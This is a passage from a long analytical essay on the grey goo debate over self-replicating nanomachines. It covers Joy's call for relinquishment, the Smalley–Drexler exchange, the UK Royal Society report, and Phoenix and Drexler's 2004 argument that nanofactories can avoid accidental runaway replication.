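Joy's contrast between self-replicating machines and a bomb holds only if the machines' reproduction number is above 1 wherever they get loose. He didn't distinguish machines that copy themselves in a vat of special chemicals from machines that can forage. He repeated the claim that a simple laboratory accident could cause grey goo, but he didn't describe the accident.

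Joy had general reasons to expect accidents. He had learned from decades of work on software that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that changes to a complex system have effects that are hard to predict. One of his examples was the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria. These replicators did become more dangerous by accident, but they could already find food and multiply before antibiotics were used, so the example doesn't show that a machine without those abilities could gain them. He had also seen runaway copying on computer networks, which he considered a nuisance because at worst it shut down a machine or a network.

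Having ruled out defensive shields, Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He didn't list the research he wanted to stop. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be much harder to check this time, because companies would be developing the technologies commercially. Inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to be willing to report their colleagues.

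Merkle replied in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as arguing that relinquishment is useless unless completely effective. If 99.99 per cent of people comply, he argues, the technology passes to the 0.01 per cent who don't, and the most responsible people will have no part in developing it. Joy's own precedent, the 1972 convention, gives Merkle some support, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

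Merkle's reply is persuasive about attacks, where one hostile group may be enough. It is weaker for accidents, because their number depends on how many laboratories do the work. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous leak every year, for an average of ten leaks a year. If a ban stopped all but one of them, and that one became ten times as likely to have a leak, it would average one leak a century. An imperfect ban could therefore prevent most accidents while doing little to stop attacks.

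Some technologists wanted a narrower kind of relinquishment than Joy did, one much closer to Freitas's moratorium. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, supported a Foresight Institute guideline that asked nanotechnologists not to develop machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. It also described a ban on physical replicators that carry their own instructions, which would still allow Merkle's broadcast architecture.

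### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Joy and Merkle both assumed that dangerous replicators were possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, denied it. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never appear.

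Smalley imagined a robot arm placing a single atom. The bonds there depend on the exact position of every nearby atom, so the robot would have to control those atoms as well. Smalley estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms in a space no more than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. If each atom needs its own manipulator, the manipulators won't fit, because they are also made of atoms. A cubic nanometre of diamond holds fewer than 200 atoms, which leaves no room for a dozen arms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem.

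The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom that can bond to the product can often bond to the tip of the arm too, and may stay there when the arm withdraws. Smalley considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this size were impossible.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, and the bonds within each molecule would keep its atoms together. Freitas and Merkle made the same case in more detail in 2004. Many reactions have only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tip brings the other. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is fine enough to move single atoms and molecules. Engineers could also use ordinary chemistry to make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk and then join them mechanically, with more room to work.

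As for stickiness, Freitas and Merkle pointed out that a builder can avoid the reactions that fail as long as enough others work. Their main example was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It joins small molecules in a set order, and neither problem stops it.

These replies refute Smalley's claim that the finger problems rule out every molecular builder, but they don't show that enough reactions work to build an entire machine out of diamond-like material. Freitas and Merkle compared the lack of a working assembler in 2004 with the lack of moon rockets in 1950. The comparison is a bit generous, since rockets had already reached space by 1950, while nobody had built even a crude assembler by 2004.

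Freitas and Merkle also noticed that both of Smalley's objections are about mechanical chemistry and have little to do with self-replication. Even if Smalley was right, he ruled out only replicators built by that method. Bacteria are proof that some molecular machinery can copy itself and survive in the wild.

### The letters of 2003

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

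Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and said that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted the examples but asked where a robot would get its enzymes. He argued that known enzymes work in water, so a robot that relied on them would need water and nutrients, and couldn't make steel, silicon, copper or most other materials of modern technology. A robot that didn't use water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

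The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reported that Smalley agreed assemblers could use tools like enzymes. Smalley did write that such tools could do precise chemistry, but he used the point to argue that either the robot was a water-based life form with many weaknesses, or Drexler had to explain the new chemistry it relied on.

Drexler replied by describing a nanofactory in which conveyors would carry molecules to machines that press them together at chosen points. It would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. Since the molecules couldn't drift about, most unwanted reactions would never start. The machines could also hold two reactants in the best alignment while they collided more than a trillion times a second. He expected well-chosen reactions to run at about a million steps a second and as reliably as a computer's switches, and he cited the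 calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book.

In his last letter, Smalley made a better objection than the one about fingers. During a reaction, many atoms have to shift together in a particular way, but an arm can push in only a few directions. Two molecules forced together will usually react, but probably not as intended. An enzyme works because it surrounds them with atoms in just the right arrangement. He thought an arm could reliably carry out very few reactions.

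Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled how long the list is. Smalley did not prove that it was short, and Drexler relied on theory where a sceptical chemist would have wanted an experiment. Even a short list might be enough, since ribosomes make an enormous variety of proteins by repeating one kind of bond. According to Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler-Smalley debate*, five of the eight readers' letters the magazine printed in January 2004 supported molecular manufacturing, one clearly opposed it and two seemed sceptical. The letter writers were a tiny, self-selected group, and the count came from Drexler's side.

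The two men were also arguing about different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-replicating robot of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler was now defending a desktop factory. Drexler still expected nanofactories to be able to build more nanofactories, but if he was right about them, no one would need to build the small, independent robot that people feared could escape. The exchange barely touched on whether a nanofactory could malfunction and produce such a robot.

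Both men had public opinion in mind. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". He had spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston, and nearly half of the 30 best student essays he read assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Drexler suspected that Smalley wanted to protect research funding by calming people with false claims of impossibility. Whatever Smalley's motives in 2003, his objections predated Joy's essay. Both finger problems had appeared in a 1997 interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

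Politicians were funding nanotechnology partly because of Drexler's promises. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to him, argued that lawmakers who talked about the field's industrial potential had molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products like stain-free trousers. Mainstream researchers therefore benefited from Drexler's vision while wanting to disown its dangers.

### A novel, a prince and a report

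In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a company in the Nevada desert loses control of swarms of microscopic machines, which reproduce, evolve and hunt people. The programmers in the story had modelled the software on predators, so they had built in some of the dangerous behaviour themselves. Baum named the novel and Joy's essay as the two notable examples of nanotechnology's darker side entering the public mind.

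In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. These were mostly very fine particles that companies were already making, and they could not copy themselves. *When small is not always beautiful*, an August 2004 editorial, describes the fear that they might damage human cells and tissues. Freitas's moratorium, by contrast, covered foraging machines that nobody had built. The press often treated the two concerns as one.

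Public alarm about grey goo was most visible in 2003, when the then Prince of Wales asked questions about nanotechnology and newspapers responded with stories about robots eating the planet. Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* traces the coverage to those questions and notes that the main source of information seemed to be Drexler's 1986 book. The article also cites the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that grey goo would break no known physical law. This is a modest claim, since the laws of physics allow many things that will never happen.

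In July 2004 the Prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He worried about ordinary products reaching the market without enough supervision, and compared the possible result to thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that had caused severe birth defects. The comparison started another round of alarmed coverage.

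By then the government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study. Many participants at a workshop for the study thought that self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), was more cautious. It treated such machines as too distant a prospect to need regulators' attention, a judgement that doesn't depend on whether Smalley was right.

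Most of the report's practical advice concerned particles. Ryan (2004), a member of the working group, explained in the article *Nanotechnology* that inhaled nanoparticles can reach the bloodstream and the brain, and that nobody knew whether this was harmful. The group recommended a new research centre to study their toxicity. It also wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, because a substance can behave differently when it is very finely divided. It found no justification for a moratorium on nanotechnology research and no need for a special regulator. In its *UK Report* (2004), the ETC Group still counted "more hits than misses".

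Public alarm was more limited than the headlines suggested. Ryan reported that fewer than 30 per cent of people had heard of nanotechnology, and that only seven members of parliament, including the minister, had spoken in a House of Commons debate on it. Fear of grey goo had helped make nanotechnology a political issue, but the resulting policy dealt almost entirely with dust and chemicals.

### Impossible or avoidable

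In June 2004, a few weeks before the report, Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing doesn't need runaway replicators. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The announcement quotes Drexler as saying that runaway replicators are possible in theory under the laws of physics, although the headline alone might suggest that he had come round to Smalley's view. The myth he rejected was that useful molecular manufacturing has to involve them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the fear had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition between countries.

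If Smalley was right that the machines are impossible, governments need no rules for them and can concentrate on matters such as toxic particles. This policy requires the least effort, but it leaves people unprepared if he was wrong. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that proving something impossible means ruling out every design anyone might think of, whereas one working design is enough to show that it is possible. Merkle had made a related complaint in January 2001, which Butler (2001) passed on to a mailing list in *Repost from Foresight re nt hazards*. Merkle wrote that weak arguments for impossibility do little to reassure anyone, and that bad science in support of a good policy is counterproductive in the end.

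If the machines are possible but avoidable, safety depends on what people choose to build. Governments then have reason to set design rules, inspect factories and watch for violations, and they have to keep doing so as designs change. Smalley's claim, if true, would rule out attacks as well as accidents, while avoiding free-range replicators would at best prevent accidents.

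## Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 case that accidents can be designed out

By the time Joy reprinted the grey goo warning in 2000, researchers designing theoretical molecular manufacturing systems had largely abandoned the kind of machine it described. Drexler had modelled his first proposals, in a 1981 scientific article and then in *Engines of Creation*, broadly on living cells, so self-copying was prominent in them. He wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. In their June 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Phoenix explained what this change meant for the risk of accidents.

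### Builders fixed inside a factory

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, feedstock molecules enter through a mechanism that sorts and orients them. Mill-like machines join the molecules in the early stages, and robot arms do the later assembly. At each of the ten successive stages, the machines are larger, handle larger parts and work more slowly. Engineers call this convergent assembly. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release about Phoenix and Drexler's paper, credits the scheme to Merkle.

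Phoenix was then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small policy group in New York that Mike Treder ran. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) described a household nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. In their design, the molecular builders, called fabricators, are fastened inside the machine and run off its power supply. A fixed fabricator is more efficient because it doesn't have to find its way around the product. It also can't work on its own, so its reproduction number outside the factory is zero. The Foresight Institute compared a fabricator pulled out of the factory to a light bulb pulled out of its socket.

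All this was still theoretical, and nobody had a working fabricator to put in a nanofactory. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Phoenix complained that earlier proposals had too little detail to judge how practical they were, and he tried to describe a nanofactory fully enough to estimate its mass, volume and power needs.

The factory as a whole could still copy itself. Freitas and Merkle put the copying time for Drexler's desktop version at about an hour, provided that it can make all its own parts. If people plugged in each new factory and kept them all supplied, one factory would become 1,024 in ten hours and about 17 million in a day, weighing some 17,000 tonnes in total. This is the "exponential manufacturing" of the paper's title. People would have to deliver 17,000 tonnes of purified chemicals and connect 17 million factories to power, and the growth would end if they stopped.

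### The blacksmith's tools

Phoenix and Drexler call such a system "autoproductive", meaning that people can use it to make its duplicate, but only with substantial outside help. Their example is a blacksmith's tools. With a hammer, tongs and an anvil, a smith can forge another hammer and another pair of tongs, and in time a complete second set. The tools have reproduced in a loose sense, but they can't multiply on their own because the smith supplies the iron, the fuel, the skill and the work.

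The new word is useful because "self-replicating" covers both the smithy and a bacterium in a pond, and people who hear it tend to think of the bacterium. A nanofactory is much faster and more automatic than a smithy, but it depends on outside help in the same way.

Self-copying alone is a poor guide to danger. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* shows this with two imaginary nanofactories. One makes tiny standard bricks called nanoblocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The other only assembles ready-made nanoblocks, which are supplied in cassettes. The second does perhaps a tenth of the work of the first, but it is easier to make self-copying because a simple assembling machine can consist entirely of nanoblocks. To copy itself, the first would also have to make the special machinery that produces the blocks, which might take a hundred times as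 much mechanism. Yet a hostile government would learn far more from capturing the first factory.

The conclusion there is that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. That seems right for abuse, but it goes too far for accidents, because copying matters if a machine can do it with whatever it finds outdoors. Neither of these machines can, since they need pressurized acetylene, which isn't available outdoors.

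But an autoproductive factory stays safe only while the help it needs comes from people who can withhold it. Suppose the owners of many nanofactories had them build robots to mine and purify raw materials, deliver them and plug in each new factory. Each factory would still be only autoproductive, but the network as a whole would need no people, like the automatic factories in Dick's "Autofac". Such a network would be large and visible and would take a great deal of deliberate work to build, so it would not be the microscopic accident people feared in 2003.

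### Instructions from outside

An assembler of the kind described in 1986 would carry its own blueprint and a computer to read it. Merkle's broadcast architecture removes both. In his early design, simple molecular constructors float in a fluid while an ordinary computer outside sends them instructions as sound waves. Each instruction is very basic, such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle quote a description of the constructors as "gutless wonders", barely able to receive and interpret one. Drexler had already suggested in *Nanosystems* that broadcast instructions could replace onboard computers.

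A constructor can therefore build a copy of itself without containing a description of itself, which von Neumann's machine could not do. Merkle's design makes the constructors smaller and simpler, and operators can switch all of them to a new product by changing the signal. Freitas and Merkle also call the arrangement "inherently safe", because a constructor that leaked out would receive no instructions. It would have no fuel either, since Merkle's early constructors drew energy from chemicals in the fluid.

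Broadcasting also prevents copying errors from being inherited because a constructor, unlike von Neumann's machine, has no tape to pass to its descendants. If a constructor comes out faulty, the computer still builds the next generation from the original instructions, so natural selection has no inherited variation to act on. Phoenix and Drexler have this in mind when they write that manufacturing systems "need have no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". An error in the master instructions would reach every constructor at once, but the operators could correct it or turn off the signal.

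As a further precaution, designers can make replicators depend on a substance that doesn't exist outside the laboratory, a design Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture. They write that broadcast control and artificial vitamins "eliminate almost any possibility" of copying outside a highly artificial setting. To copy itself, an escaped machine would have to find both a signal and a chemical that are missing from its surroundings.

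Freitas and Merkle compare the broadcast architecture to the living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messenger molecules and up to ten million ribosomes build whatever proteins the messages describe. The comparison also reveals a weakness, because ribosomes that receive a virus's messages build its proteins just as readily. Likewise, constructors that obey any correctly formatted signal would be harmless if they leaked but easy to hijack.

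Phoenix and Treder proposed securing nanofactories with cryptography. Each factory would check that a design carried a valid digital signature from a central library, and would permanently disable itself if anyone disconnected it from the network. They thought such controls could be "virtually unbreakable", though makers of phones and games consoles have not achieved this.

Developers had also begun to write rules. The Foresight guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute says Drexler, Merkle and ten others took part. The first development principle in the June 2000 draft prohibited free-range replicators, but the draft still allowed replicators in vats and factories.

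A voluntary rule is hard to keep if breaking it brings a large advantage. Phoenix and Drexler tried to show that manufacturers who followed the rule would give up nothing they wanted.

### The argument step by step

Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Purified feedstock, instructions from outside and a fixed frame are all that useful molecular manufacturing needs.
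2. A free-range replicator has to digest mixed matter, carry its own description and move about.
3. Each of these extra abilities takes up space, energy and design effort without improving the goods, so adding it makes a worse product.
4. The abilities are too complicated to appear unless somebody designs them.
5. Therefore nobody who is trying to manufacture things will make a free-range replicator by mistake.

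The first premise depends on Drexler's calculations, which no experiment had confirmed. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because if Smalley was right that mechanical chemistry doesn't work well enough for a factory, the same method couldn't produce grey goo either.

For the third premise, which is about economics, Phoenix and Drexler argue that factories are simpler and more efficient than swarms of self-copying machines. One refinery can purify chemicals for thousands of nanofactories, whereas every copy of a foraging machine would have to carry its own. Putting a blueprint and a computer in every copy would be similarly wasteful. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003), a response to a *New York Times Magazine* article, compares the tabletop factory to a drill press or a lathe, which can't run wild.

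This argument is persuasive where people can deliver supplies, but less so where delivery is expensive or impossible, or where the raw material is free and widely scattered. Moore's artificial plants of 1956 were supposed to make money because they would gather their own materials on the seashore. Engineers might also want some of these abilities for purposes other than manufacturing. A robot that cleans up an oil spill has to move about and break down a messy mixture of chemicals, and its makers would consider both abilities improvements. Phoenix and Treder accepted that designers would sometimes want products able to manipulate chemicals, and said that such products would need careful control from the design stage onwards.

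The fourth premise can't rest on errors being rare. Phoenix and Treder cite *Nanosystems* for failure rates below one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If a factory of that weight took one operation per atom to build, and one operation in a quadrillion failed, it would contain 50 billion mistakes. We can still expect no grey goo from them because a misplaced atom usually does nothing or spoils a part. A digestive system needs many working parts that fit together, which scattered faults don't produce.

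Evolution builds complicated organs out of small errors by keeping the useful ones and adding to them over many generations. Errors have no chance to accumulate in a factory that builds every copy from the same checked instructions. The fourth premise is therefore strong for the kind of machine Phoenix and Drexler recommend. It would fail for a machine whose designers let it carry its own instructions, copy them imperfectly and compete for food. Freitas made this exception in 2000 for people who breed replicators on purpose.

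### Five abilities in one small package

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the second premise more specific by listing five abilities that a grey goo machine would have to combine. Freitas and Merkle quote the list at length.

| Ability | What grey goo would need | What a nanofactory has |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | A way to travel through the environment | None |
| Shell | A thin barrier against stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | One casing around the whole factory |
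| Control | A complete blueprint and computers to read it | Instructions through a single outside connection |
| Metabolism | Chemistry that breaks random matter down into simple feedstock | Purified feedstock and a power supply |
| Fabrication | Machinery that turns feedstock into more machines | Fabricators, inert when disconnected |

In its statement of 14 December 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described the same functions in ordinary prose and added that a machine missing any one of them could not be grey goo.

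Two months later, Phoenix gave a slightly different list, which Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004) reproduces. It includes a metabolism, a fabricator, a control computer with full blueprints and a protective shell, but leaves out mobility. Mobility is probably the least demanding of the five, since pollen cannot propel itself and Freitas's airborne machines would drift on the wind.

A virus has no metabolism or fabricator of its own, but it multiplies by using those of living cells. Similarly, whether a machine needs all five abilities to replicate depends on what its surroundings provide. In a town full of nanofactories, a stray machine might get its parts and instructions from them. It could spread only where people keep nanofactories, so it couldn't consume a forest, but it could still be a serious self-propagating failure.

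The Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, points out that bacteria have all five abilities. The combination is therefore physically possible in something a few thousandths of a millimetre long.

### "Cannot" and "can be avoided"

Phoenix and Drexler conclude both that runaway replication "cannot happen by accident" and that "all risk of accidental runaway replication can be avoided". They support the second claim by arguing that people can design, build and use efficient manufacturing systems without ever making a device with the extra abilities grey goo would need.

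That reason supports only the second, much weaker claim. It shows that there is at least one safe way to do molecular manufacturing. For accidents to be impossible, everyone would have to choose a safe way, or the other ways would also have to be incapable of causing accidents.

The third premise is meant to close the gap by holding that people won't add dangerous abilities they gain nothing from. But this is a prediction about what engineers will want, and it may not hold for all of them. Freitas and Merkle, who agreed that manufacturing could be safe, conceded in 2004 that somebody might build free-range replicators even if they were undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary.

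An invented example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose a machine lacks all five abilities, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing through some fault or careless change of design. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all five is

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

or one in a quadrillion. If the machine already has four of them, the probability is one in a thousand, which is a trillion times higher. A loose fabricator would be in between, since it already has the machinery for fabrication and lacks the other four, which gives 10⁻¹².

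One in a thousand is much too high for a random fault that creates a metabolism, so the true figures for a nanofactory should be far lower. But the chances may not be independent. Engineers who want a machine to work unattended in a remote place would probably add a shell, a blueprint and a way of using local materials all at once, because all three serve that purpose. A tiny risk per machine can also add up. With 10¹⁵ machines, each with an independent risk of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of at least one runaway is about 63 per cent.

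A self-copying asteroid miner could plausibly start with most of the abilities needed for runaway replication. The Lifeboat Foundation argues that grey goo would be substantially easier to design for space than for Earth, and that automated mining machines might release it accidentally. The miner would have to get its materials from raw rock, without outside supplies, so its designers would be adding abilities that make a household factory worse. If they relied on a counter to stop it after a set number of copies, a single fault in the counter might be enough to cause runaway replication. Such a machine would be adapted to rock and vacuum and might work very badly in a meadow, but it would still be a counterexample to the claim that useful replicators never need to forage.

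A nanofactory that stayed safe itself could still build a dangerous machine. Phoenix and Treder wrote that an unrestricted factory could build weapons, grey goo or anything else it was programmed to make. Household factories would accept only approved designs, and Phoenix and Treder saw no risk of grey goo from them "as long as the restrictions work as planned". Somebody would first have to deliberately design a grey goo machine. Once the design file existed, however, a leak, a mistaken approval or an underestimate of how fast the machine would spread could count as an accident. The paper itself cites the Morris worm of 1988, a program designed to copy itself that spread much further than its author intended.

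The Center's publications express different degrees of certainty about grey goo. In April 2003 it issued a report on 11 risks of molecular nanotechnology. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) quotes the report's warning about "free-floating, foraging self-replicators" that might eat the biosphere. Phoenix and Treder, in a paper they revised that December, called grey goo "unlikely, but still possible". Yet the Center's statement of 14 December said there was no risk of producing it by accident at any point. These positions are compatible if the earlier ones refer to deliberate construction. But the statement relied on designs in *Nanosystems* that were already 11 years old, so its firmer wording was not due to a new engineering result.

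Avoiding the risk would also take continuous work. Phoenix and Treder expected that a second, independent project to develop molecular manufacturing would be far easier than the first, and far more dangerous. They wanted to distribute restricted factories widely so that fewer people would have a reason to start such a project. Their plan would put machines capable of building almost anything into ordinary homes and rely on locks, inspectors and a central library to limit what they built.

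Phoenix and Drexler's recommendation fits the weaker claim better. They wrote that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". If governments enforced such a ban, it would prevent accidents as well as attacks by stopping people from building machines that need only a fault or two to replicate out of control. Its supporters would need to define "resembling" broadly enough to include an asteroid miner with a counter.

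Phoenix and Drexler's argument is still very strong against the accident people feared in 2003, in which an ordinary factory machine breaks down and starts consuming the countryside. The only accidents it doesn't rule out begin with someone building or designing a machine that already has most of what it needs to replicate in the wild.

### Weapons, and what Drexler would have changed

Phoenix and Drexler thought ordinary weapons made by nanofactories were a greater danger than grey goo. In the paper's abstract, they say such weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, and they recommend treating the problem as one of military competition and arms control. In February 2004, in a passage the Kurzweil Library reproduces, Phoenix had argued that weapons could cause destruction much faster than grey goo and be "much more controllable, hence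 easier to justify using".

The speed of exponential manufacturing is part of the problem. If factories double every hour, a country that starts ten hours before its rival has about a thousand times the rival's capacity, as long as its feedstock lasts. Both sides would then have a reason to start early and to strike before they fell behind. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix list a fast-moving arms race leading to global war first among the dangers, followed by economic disruption and oppressive government on a world scale.

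Drexler went further in *Times Higher Education*, a British weekly for academics, on 18 June 2004. Because factories are simpler and more efficient, he wrote, "there is no incentive for anyone" to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. The Center, which employed his co-author, thought some people might have an incentive. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, it accepted that grey goo had essentially no military or commercial value, but thought a blackmailer might use it, and worried about irresponsible hobbyists. The number of computer viruses suggested that some people can't resist creating and releasing something that copies itself. The record of states isn't entirely reassuring either, since the Soviet Union secretly turned smallpox, which is contagious, into a weapon.

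Drexler also explained in the article why he had described the worst case in 1986. He had feared that excitement about the benefits of nanotechnology, such as cures for cancer, would lead people to ignore the dangers, and he still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out. He had expected to make readers uneasy, but he hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology.

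Drexler also had not foreseen that "nanotechnology" would become the name for a wide range of almost unrelated research. He said that efforts to distance those fields from grey goo had led to false denials that molecular manufacturing was possible at all. He also complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later as warning of powerful weapons.

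In hindsight, he would have started describing desktop factories sooner. Readers would then have pictured "a bulky machine with a fan, small rubber feet" that was no more mobile than a printer, and might have thought more about what its owners would make with it. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a competitive world, including any unintended consequences.

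He would also have picked a less catchy name, "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he suggested would have given the scenario a lower profile. It surely would have, but the name implies that nobody could cause the disaster by accident, and Drexler himself had warned in 1986 of accidents with replicating assemblers.

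## How the argument has fared for machines and organisms since 2004

After 2004, the engineers who had worked hardest on grey goo mostly stopped worrying about accidents and began to worry that someone might build a runaway replicator on purpose. Nobody could check whether they were right about the machines, because nobody built any. Biologists have since provided two cases that test parts of the argument: clusters of frog cells that copied themselves without being designed to, and a proposed bacterium that might survive in the wild as soon as somebody made it.

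### From accidents to intent

In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle called accidents and malfunctions the "least problematic danger" of a new technology. Engineers try to design products that work, and companies that sell faulty ones lose customers and lose lawsuits. Freitas and Merkle still expected some accidents, and they expected society to handle these much as it handles fires, with an extinguisher for a burning pan, sprinklers for an office and air tankers for a forest.

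Fire is a fair comparison in that it also spreads by itself until it runs out of fuel. But fire brigades learned from countless small fires, and nobody would have had that practice with free-range replicators. The threat of lawsuits is also a limited deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does.

Freitas seems to have become slightly less confident. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, reused much of the book's text but changed its claim that the emergency response "will be equally effective" to "may be". In the essay, he also qualified the book's claim that people have always coped with replicators. He wrote that invasive species show that the living world needs time to adjust to a new replicator, so people might have to step in to prevent severe damage.

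Abuse worried him more, and he didn't have only governments in mind. Both the book and the essay describe a newspaper report of February 2004 on the people behind computer viruses. The journalist Clive Thompson found that the most skilled authors often published their code without releasing it, and some sent copies straight to antivirus companies. Less skilled people, nicknamed "script kiddies", then downloaded the code and set it loose without really understanding it. An Austrian programmer showed Thompson a free program that asked a few questions and produced a malicious file to order. (The file was a Trojan horse, which doesn't copy itself, but the program shows how little skill a user needs once somebody else has done the work.)

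A release of this kind is hard to class as either an accident or an attack. The author doesn't release the program, and the person who does may not know how far it will spread, so it could cause a disaster that neither intended. But with molecular machines, the hobbyist would need both a finished design and an unrestricted factory.

Freitas wanted governments to ban every artificial replicator that wasn't "inherently safe", meaning one that can't survive mutation and doesn't compete with living things for resources. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, suggest meeting the first condition by encrypting the blueprint a replicator carries, so that any copying error turns it into gibberish. The altered copy could build nothing, so its reproduction number would be zero. This would stop a line of machines from evolving, but a builder could still leave the encryption out.

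In May 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. In the version that became law, the study covered only whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to make things.

Some people doubted that replicators had become unnecessary. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post from within the Foresight Institute, describes a dinner with the inventor Ray Kurzweil around the release of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil suspected that the institute had turned away from self-replicating assemblers largely for political reasons, and he thought people would still need them as a defence against hostile ones. If he was right about defence, at least one group has a reason to build the machines that Drexler had said nobody had an incentive to build.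 Freitas had hoped in 2000 for defensive machines that couldn't copy themselves, but he hadn't shown that they would be enough.

### Placing carbon on diamond

Freitas and Merkle also tried to develop the technology. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, planned to place atoms on diamond with a mechanical tip, assemble complex structures the same way, run vast numbers of tips in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

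Nearly all the work they published was theoretical. One computer study simulated a tip placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded readily to the surface, but when the tip rose again, pulling the pair off took less energy than leaving it behind. A tip containing germanium failed to deposit the atoms in four out of five simulated attempts, and one containing silicon failed every time. This was much like the "sticky fingers" problem that Smalley had described in 2001. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time. The first study also found that two loaded tips would fuse if they touched, which is a problem for a factory that needs enormous numbers of them.

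Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticised the whole approach in 2004, led the only experimental team. The team began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poor images of the surface. It used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely fine tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team then changed to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch.

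The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay, remembers following the project for years until it "petered out", and says that diamond surfaces proved as difficult to work with as early critics had warned. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope.

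These results don't prove the method impossible, because one small team spent less than a year on diamond and couldn't see the surface well enough to tell whether a placement had worked. But the programme stopped at its first step, so the later steps, including the factory, are still only designs.

### Chemical objections to dry machines

The blogger bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, argued more broadly against the prospect of any microscopic replicator that works differently from living cells and outperforms them.

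If such a machine were dry inside, its parts would clump together, because surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale when there is no water between them. A vacuum would be worse, because some gas would leak in with the materials the machine has to take in, and pumping it out would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary microbes.

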